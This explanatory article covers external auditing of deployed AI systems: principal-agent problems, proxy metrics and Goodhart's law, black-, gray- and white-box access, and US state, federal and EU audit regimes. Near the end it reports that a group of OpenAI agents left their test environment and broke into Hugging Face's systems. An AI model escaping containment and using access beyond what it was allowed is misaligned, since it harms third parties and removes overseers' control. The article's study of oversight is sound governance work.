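# Delegated oversight of deployed AI systems: external auditors and proxy metrics

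## The parties to an AI audit and what is delegated

In delegated oversight, the people who bear a technology's risks leave the checking of it to someone better placed to do it. For artificial intelligence (AI), those people are mostly members of the public, who use chatbots, coding tools and automated agents, or are affected by other people's use of them, but cannot inspect the underlying models. Governments act on their behalf and have begun to rely on outside experts. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to audits in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Two months later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails, including checks on developers by independent experts, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the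 sand*.

The public relies on a legislature or a regulator, and the regulator relies on an auditor who knows how to examine an AI system. The auditor relies on the developer for access to the system and on metrics for evidence of safety, because nobody can observe safety directly. The developer relies on a model whose behaviour it shaped through training but cannot fully predict. A failure at any point in this chain can leave the public with a false belief about safety, even if everyone else in the chain did careful work.

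### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who takes it on the agent. The agent knows more about the work and may have different interests. For example, when someone takes a car with squealing brakes to a garage, the mechanic can see whether the discs need replacing, but the owner has to rely on the mechanic's word when deciding whether to pay for new ones. This problem is called hidden information. If the owner agrees and goes home, there is also a problem of hidden action, because the owner cannot tell from the bill whether the mechanic fitted the discs carefully or in a hurry.

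Hidden information can spoil a whole market through adverse selection. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones will pay only for average quality, so good sellers find the price too low and leave, which lowers the average further. Hidden action leads to moral hazard, where an agent has a reason to take less care because nobody can see its effort and its carelessness harms someone else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of adverse selection among AI developers, since a careful company pays for safety work while a less careful one can make much the same claims without spending as much.

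An AI auditor is roughly like a second mechanic whom a car owner pays to check a repair. The auditor is also an agent. The principal cannot see how carefully the auditor worked, and the auditor may want to stay on good terms with the developer, especially if the developer pays for the audit. The auditor also needs access to the system. If the developer withholds that access and shares only limited information, even an honest, competent audit can be nearly worthless.

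AI auditors often have several principals. A regulator, an insurer, an investor and a business customer may all read the same report. The insurer uses it to price risk, the regulator uses it to decide whether there are grounds to act against the company, and an audit that satisfies one of them may be far too shallow for another.

At the bottom of the chain, the developer is itself a principal and delegates work to the model. Principal-agent theory fits this relationship less closely, because it was developed for people and firms that understand a contract and respond to pay or punishment, and a model is not paid. The gap in knowledge still applies, since a developer can watch a model behave well in ten thousand conversations and still not know what it will do in the next one.

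### Audit, evaluation and verification

People use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, and may call a few hours of model testing an audit. An evaluation measures what a model or system does, such as how often it gives working instructions for making a poison. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit systematically examines evidence about an organisation or system against a claim or a standard, so that other people can rely on the result. It usually includes evaluations and verifications. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the study of organisations as well as models, and use "assessment" as the umbrella term.

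In an evaluation, a model might refuse 998 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. An auditor would still need to know whether customers use that same version of the model, whether the developer had seen the test requests beforehand, and whether the developer ran other tests that it did not report.

In a first-party check, a developer examines its own product. In a second-party check, the other party to a deal examines it, as when a hospital tests an assistant before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner has no stake in the deal. Insiders know the most but have the most reason to be lenient, so outsiders are easier to believe even though they usually see less. Some arrangements fall between these categories. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have assessed the safety of each other's systems as competitors, rather than as customers or disinterested parties.

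Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for rigorous third-party work on the most capable systems, with deep and secure access to information that the developer does not publish. They conclude that such auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any paying user. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They rank that review among the first examples of the lowest of their four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

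### What "deployed" covers

A deployed system is a model in use, together with the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring around it. These additions matter because a model that is harmless behind a strict filter can be dangerous without the filter and with internet access. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early account from a company that set out to become an external auditor, describes deployment as a set of choices about who may use a system, when, and with what powers.

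Under the definition that Brundage and colleagues adopt, a company deploys a system once it makes the system available for direct, economically relevant use, whether by customers or by its own staff. Including internal use matters because a developer may keep its most capable model for internal research and never sell it, and a test of its public products would miss the model that most needs checking. Staff may also work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public one.

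The definition also raises a problem of timing. Developers often change a system after outsiders have assessed it, without giving those outsiders access to reassess it. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to go out of date within days or weeks, and they want reports to list the conditions under which their findings hold.

### Why regulators hand the work over

The most obvious reason to delegate testing is expertise. Few legislators can design a test for whether a model would help someone break into a computer network, and people who can are scarce. A specialist team can also rewrite its tests when a new model arrives, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

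Governments cannot order developers to publish everything and let the public judge, because some of the material should stay confidential. A full description of a safety filter would help people get round it, and companies also hold trade secrets, customer data and details of weapons-related tests. An auditor can read such material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion, but the public must then trust the auditor without seeing the evidence.

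An audit's credibility depends on the auditor's independence. A developer's safety team works under the same deadlines as the rest of the company. Apollo Research feared that internal auditors would go easy on colleagues to avoid slowing them down, and might soften their findings without being asked. An external auditor who works with several companies can also find a weakness in one company's system and check for it in the others. Some evidence suggests that external testing changes products. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed, though these cases do not show how many problems the testers missed.

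Apollo Research warned that delegating oversight to auditors can create false confidence, enable "safety washing" (using an audit for show), and lead developers to focus on satisfying the audit and little else. It also argued that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them to improve safety. Without that authority, developers can choose to ignore the recommendations.

### Government testers or private auditors

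Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors do most of the work of checking AI companies, while public authorities set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They argue against relying mainly on the state because government agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists, they adapt slowly to new kinds of model, and the work needs long-running access to proprietary material. They also worry about giving governments too much power, since governments will already write the rules, enforce them and make national security decisions about AI.

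The paper takes this model from financial auditing and acknowledges that the model has failed there, at Enron and Wirecard among other companies. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, whose line of work would grow under the proposal.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine auditing regimes, many of them in high-risk industries, divides the work differently. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, because of the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a gray-box test falls somewhere between. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits,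 security audits and black-box tests more efficiently. Both papers recommend a mixed system, but they disagree about who should examine the internal workings of the most dangerous models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best test so far of using a government body as the auditor. The government founded it in 2023, and it describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and in October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so lack of money is not its main handicap.

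Access has been harder to secure. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee and said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, nonetheless told reporters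 that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

This episode weakens the case for voluntary access more than the case for public testing. A private auditor in London would not have had access to Mythos 5.1 either, since Anthropic gave the model to nobody outside the United States. AISI had no legal right to the model, and technical skill cannot make up for that. The episode does support the worry that diplomacy and national security can determine what state testers get to see.

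A state body has more freedom to report its conclusions after an audit. In November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted the letter. A private assessor under a confidential contract may have less freedom to publish such a warning, since Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of private assessments.

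### Measures that stand in for safety

Public and private auditors both care about a target property, such as whether a system will refuse to help people commit serious crimes. They cannot measure this property directly, even with access to the system, so they choose a proxy metric, a quantity they can measure and hope will move with the target. Schools do the same when they use exam marks to judge how much their pupils have learned.

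The best-known warning about such measures comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Later writers extended the point to measurement in general, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in a 1997 paper on British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar idea, in versions dating back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell went beyond Goodhart in including damage to the process itself; he thought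 that teaching to the test makes a school's scores misleading and its teaching worse.

### A developer's claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a general-purpose assistant that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day. The developer claims that the assistant answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. A regulator appoints an auditor to find out whether the claim is true.

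| Party | What it has to go on | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The published claim and news of any accidents | A useful assistant that does not help dangerous people |
| Regulator | The claim, the auditor's report and reported incidents | A finding it can defend and act on |
| Auditor | Its own tests, plus the records and system versions that the developer supplies | An accurate finding, a good name and probably more work |
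| Developer | All its internal test results, its logs of real use and its plans for the next update | Sales, a release on schedule and a claim that survives the audit |
| Model | The text in front of it and whatever training left in its parameters | Nothing that the example needs to assume; training favoured responses that scored well |

At a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, just above what the developer claims, the assistant gives 100 dangerous answers a day, or 36,500 a year. A slightly lower rate would make the claim true but barely change the daily number. An auditor can check the rate, but the regulator has to decide whether roughly 100 such answers a day is acceptable. That decision surely depends on what the answers contain, since one category may include both lock-picking tips and instructions for making a nerve agent.

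The rate is hard to check even when nobody cheats. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests that are typical of the real ones and independent of each other. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the assistant answers none of them. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the assistant gives 200 dangerous answers a day and the claim is plainly false, but there is still about a 14% chance that it answers none of the auditor's requests.

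The car owner's two problems also arise in an AI audit. The first is hidden information. The developer may know from its logs that the assistant fails far more often in some languages than in English, while the auditor, who has no access to the logs, tests only in English. The second arises when the
system changes after the audit. A month later, an engineer might loosen the filter because customers complain that the assistant refuses too many innocent questions. The regulator would still have a favourable report on a system that the company no longer runs.

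## How laws and agreements assign oversight to auditors

The law or agreement behind the first audit determines whether the regulator in that example could order a new one after the engineer loosened the filter. Such laws and agreements differ in what triggers an audit, who picks the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, who reads the report, and how much of this a company can legally refuse. The main American ones are all recent, and their central duties begin between December 2026 and January 2029.

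### The White House accord

The loosest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Mascellino describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives all their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

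The accord does not tie the outside assessment to a particular event, such as the release of a new model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. Instead, the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards.

According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's task is to check whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could give a clean report on a weak filter that works as designed. The report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves showing it to a regulator or the public.

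The accord has no legal force, though its text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts the accord with a June 2026 order in which Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release. The firm also reports that a new federal task force Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

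Members of the task force and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards for the controls they will assess. A good auditor might use that month to influence the standards, but the published dates do not give it the right to do so.

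### California regulates the auditors

California began by regulating AI auditors, without requiring companies to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two complementary laws. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO).

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Applicants describe their standards and procedures and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, and the agency publishes this information. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject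 of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to please the company.

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The field is young, so such standards may not exist yet. The report they give the company must list the deficiencies they found, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. The law does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the state. A member of the public can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the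 case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the independence requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

To become an IVO, an auditor must convince the agency that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics for doing so. Its application includes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The state therefore vets the auditors but leaves much of the choice of proxy metrics to them. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any particular company.

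According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any developer to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. A company there can therefore still assess itself, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the audits as required. The article quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that Californians "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

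### What changed between the drafts

Legislators also narrowed what counts as an audit. In an earlier version of SB 813, a covered audit assessed whether an AI system or model met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. Another draft, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, included a second kind of covered audit, against an "advanced safety standard", and would have created a state commission for AI standards. The enacted laws have no commission, and their covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models without establishing whether any of them is safe. Specialists who only test models for dangerous abilities may not need to register.

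The biggest change was to how much an audit counts in court. The first AI version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the injured person proves the rest of the case. Legislators then replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Later drafts dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

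A legal commentary on the two laws, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), advises that an audit can help reduce liability. This is true, but the law does not guarantee it, and an injured person's lawyer might use the audit report against the company if it lists many deficiencies that were never fixed. By dropping the legal shield, the legislature removed one of the main reasons for a company to pay for an audit it does not need, but also a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier in the state. That was probably the right choice, even though it means fewer voluntary audits.

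Newsom has since brought the timetable forward. SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to build the register. An executive order of 18 September moved the criteria to 1 May 2027 and the main work on the register to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

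### The California panel's recommendations

The same order asked for expert advice on stronger laws, including whether to place auditors permanently inside AI companies. Newsom released the resulting report on 18 November. Its four advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of technology; and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who has long argued for licensed private regulators.

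The panel would replace most of the voluntary parts of the September laws. The state would set baseline standards, and AI companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that companies no longer choose who examines them.

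If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an emergency shutdown. That would give auditors' recommendations some of the regulatory backing that Apollo Research called for. The panel would also let the government limit the use of AI to design its successors.

The report covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors argue that a working system of credentialed auditors would make those harms easier to evaluate later, though an auditor skilled at testing whether a model helps people make bioweapons may not know how to test for bias in hiring. None of the recommendations is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

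### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois has gone further than California in law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies Illinois as the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. New York City already required bias audits of some hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act already required audits of large online platforms.

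As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

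The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes. For security reasons, the developer may make auditors read these on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

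The weak point is the standard, because the Act has each developer write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework has to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The developer also sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. The auditor then assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow the framework. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass while a company with a strict one failed on a few points. The Act still improves on the accord, because the developer has to publish the framework and any significant change to it, with reasons, so outsiders can see how strict it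 is.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The two authorities can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions. The Act also exempts any unredacted reports that they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected them to obtain some, although it did not give them a clear right to unredacted reports.

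A developer that skips the audit, withholds a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

Under this law, the engineer who loosened the filter would probably not trigger a new audit. Audits run on a fixed schedule, so the regulator might wait up to a year for the next one. Between audits, the developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A modest change to a filter could trigger neither requirement, although it might break a promise in the company's framework.

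Supporters and critics of compulsory audits both worry about auditing for show. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Bauer-Kahan said that strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in the same article that companies that commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The Illinois Act is vulnerable to this because a developer can reduce its legal obligations by promising less. The panel's state-set standards would prevent this if the state could write good ones.

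### A federal law that does not yet exist

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements for AI into federal law. It has some support in both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September 2026. It had not become law when Jefferson Public Radio covered it in October, and Trump's preference for self-policing makes its prospects doubtful. O'Shaughnessy thinks the United States needs a domestic framework before countries can build an international one for evaluating commercial AI.

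The bill also matters to the states. Illinois plans to let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, if the federal rules are substantially equivalent and require independent audits that are at least as strict. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it imposes no requirements. A federal law with weak tests should not qualify either, unless Congress also overrode the state laws.

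### Two kinds of outside assessment in the EU

Two parts of the European Union's AI Act give a role to outside assessors. They evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and sometimes check whether systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or border control, meet legal requirements before the systems go on sale.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are strictest for those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act does not require outside evaluators. Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves.

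The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. A signatory can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company in a hurry little reason to search hard. The company selects the evaluators and includes any available reports from them in the file it gives to the European AI Office, which supervises these models. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

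High-risk systems go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these systems never go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such checks. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, assesses its own product and declares that it complies. Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, need a notified body if the maker has not fully applied the official technical standards or if none exist. AI in a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, generally goes through that product's usual procedure.

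Makers can normally choose among notified bodies but not the requirements, and a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. The EU's rules therefore address the loosened filter most clearly, at least for high-risk systems and substantial modifications. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

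### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a more ambitious form of delegation. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. Governments would set the outcomes, and each regulator would design its own rules, tests and monitoring to achieve them. Companies could choose their regulator, and regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

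For the assistant in the earlier example, the government might set a limit of 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 dangerous requests. One private regulator might require constant access to the developer's logs, while another might send thousands of disguised test requests each week. If both kept their clients under the limit, the government would not need to choose between the methods, and developers would move to the cheaper regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would let rules keep up with the technology, which legislation cannot do, while elected governments still set the goals.

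Private regulators could end up competing on leniency, because a company may prefer a regulator that asks few questions, and a strict one could lose its clients. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, made a similar point about AI audits to Jefferson Public Radio. She compared them with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

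Hadfield and Clark propose that the government regulate the regulators, with the power to withdraw the licence of one whose clients miss the required outcomes. That works if the government can measure the outcomes for itself. For example, a city can count the crashes of self-driving taxis and soon identify a regulator whose clients crash too often. Rare disasters are much harder to regulate this way. Suppose that a strict regulator's clients have a combined 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government could not tell them apart from those records, and would not want to wait until there were enough catastrophes to compare.

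For the worst risks, then, the government would have to judge private regulators by proxies such as test results, and a lenient regulator would have a strong incentive to prefer tests that its clients pass. The first AI version of SB 813 had a partly similar design, in which approved private bodies would have set requirements and certified models, and certified companies would have gained a legal defence. If the state assigned auditors, as the panel suggested, they would no longer have an incentive to please clients to win business. This would also remove much of the competition that is meant to make regulatory markets better than ordinary regulation. That seems worthwhile for catastrophic risks, because competition can improve safety only if someone can tell which regulator is doing better.

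### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What triggers an audit | Who selects the auditor | Standard | Who sees the report | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No set event; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | The company | The company's controls work as intended | Board committee | Nothing in law |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The company's choice | The company, from registered auditors once the 2029 rule starts | Recognised industry standards where they exist; IVOs propose metrics | The company | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
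| California panel's proposal | Training, development and deployment | Possibly the state | Baseline set by the state | Not yet law | Testing would be compulsory |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The company | The Act and the company's own framework | The company; public and state see a redacted copy | Audit and publication, with civil penalties |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation of a model with systemic risk, with exceptions | The company | The Code's evaluation requirements | European AI Office | The Act's duties; signing the Code is voluntary |
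| EU conformity assessment by a notified body | Sale of certain high-risk systems, or substantial modification | Usually the maker | The Act's requirements and technical standards | The maker; authorities can ask for it | Compulsory where the Act requires a notified body |
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Set by the private regulator | The company, from licensed regulators | Outcomes set by government | Depends on the licence terms | Buying regulation would be compulsory |

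## What auditors examine in a system already in use

An audit of a deployed system tends to follow the same steps, whatever law or agreement it falls under. The auditor and the company agree on scope and access, and the auditor then tests the system, reads documents and interviews staff. The company checks the draft report for factual errors before the auditor issues a conclusion, which should hold only for a limited time. Even a careful audit can miss a risk if the system the auditor examined differs from the one people use.

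### Agreeing on the scope

The developer of the hypothetical assistant claims that it answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Before testing this, the auditor has to ask which deployments the claim covers. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day. 95% come through the developer's own app, where it answers 1 in 2,000. The other 5% come through business customers' products that run without the filter, where it answers 30 in 1,000. The assistant then answers about 198 dangerous requests a day, nearly twice what the claim allows, but an audit of the app alone would find the claim true.

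METR's review for OpenAI shows how narrow a scope can be. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI ran experiments to see whether a malicious user could retrain it to cross the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the methodology of those experiments, following OpenAI's guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. It made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The review was useful, but it covered only the company's experiments and was not an outside finding that the model is safe.

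Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and to adjust the scope when new issues emerge. An auditor who came across the unfiltered products halfway through could then test them, whereas under a fixed scope the auditor could only list them as unexamined.

### What each kind of access allows

"Access" covers several things a developer can grant separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it.

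With black-box access, the auditor can send requests to the assistant and read its answers, estimate how often it gives dangerous answers, and look for ways around its refusals. The auditor learns more if the developer also supplies a version without the filter or the trained refusals. If that version answers 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the public version answers none, nearly all the safety comes from the safeguards, and the auditor should spend its time trying to break them. Some developers also share the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. An auditor can use this to help tell whether the model could not do a task or declined to.

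Gray-box access also lets auditors see some of the numbers behind a model's answers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting to comply with a request it should refuse. A black-box tester who sends the request ten times would get ten refusals about 82% of the time, while a gray-box tester could find the problem in one attempt by checking the probabilities.

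White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model as it processes text, work out which small changes to a request would alter the answer, and retrain the model. If a few hours of retraining makes the model stop refusing dangerous requests and answer them correctly, it already had the dangerous knowledge. That finding matters from the day of release if anyone can download the model, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, it matters mainly if someone steals the model or the developer lets customers retrain it.

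Even white-box access doesn't show how people use the assistant, so the auditor also needs information such as logs, deployment settings, internal test results and details of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders get limited information and often can't verify it.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three packages, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest that the least extensive package might suit a minor update and the most extensive might suit a large jump in capabilities. This is sensible, but someone has to decide that an update is minor before any outsider has tested it.

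Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

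### Tests, documents and interviews

Tests have to match the way people use the system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. If the system can also browse the web and run programs, the auditor should give it both direct questions and long tasks in which a dangerous step comes up along the way.

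Documents can reveal what tests cannot, such as results the developer left out of its published report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

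Auditors may also have more material than they can read. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". This made the auditors principals themselves, relying on agents whose work they could not fully check.

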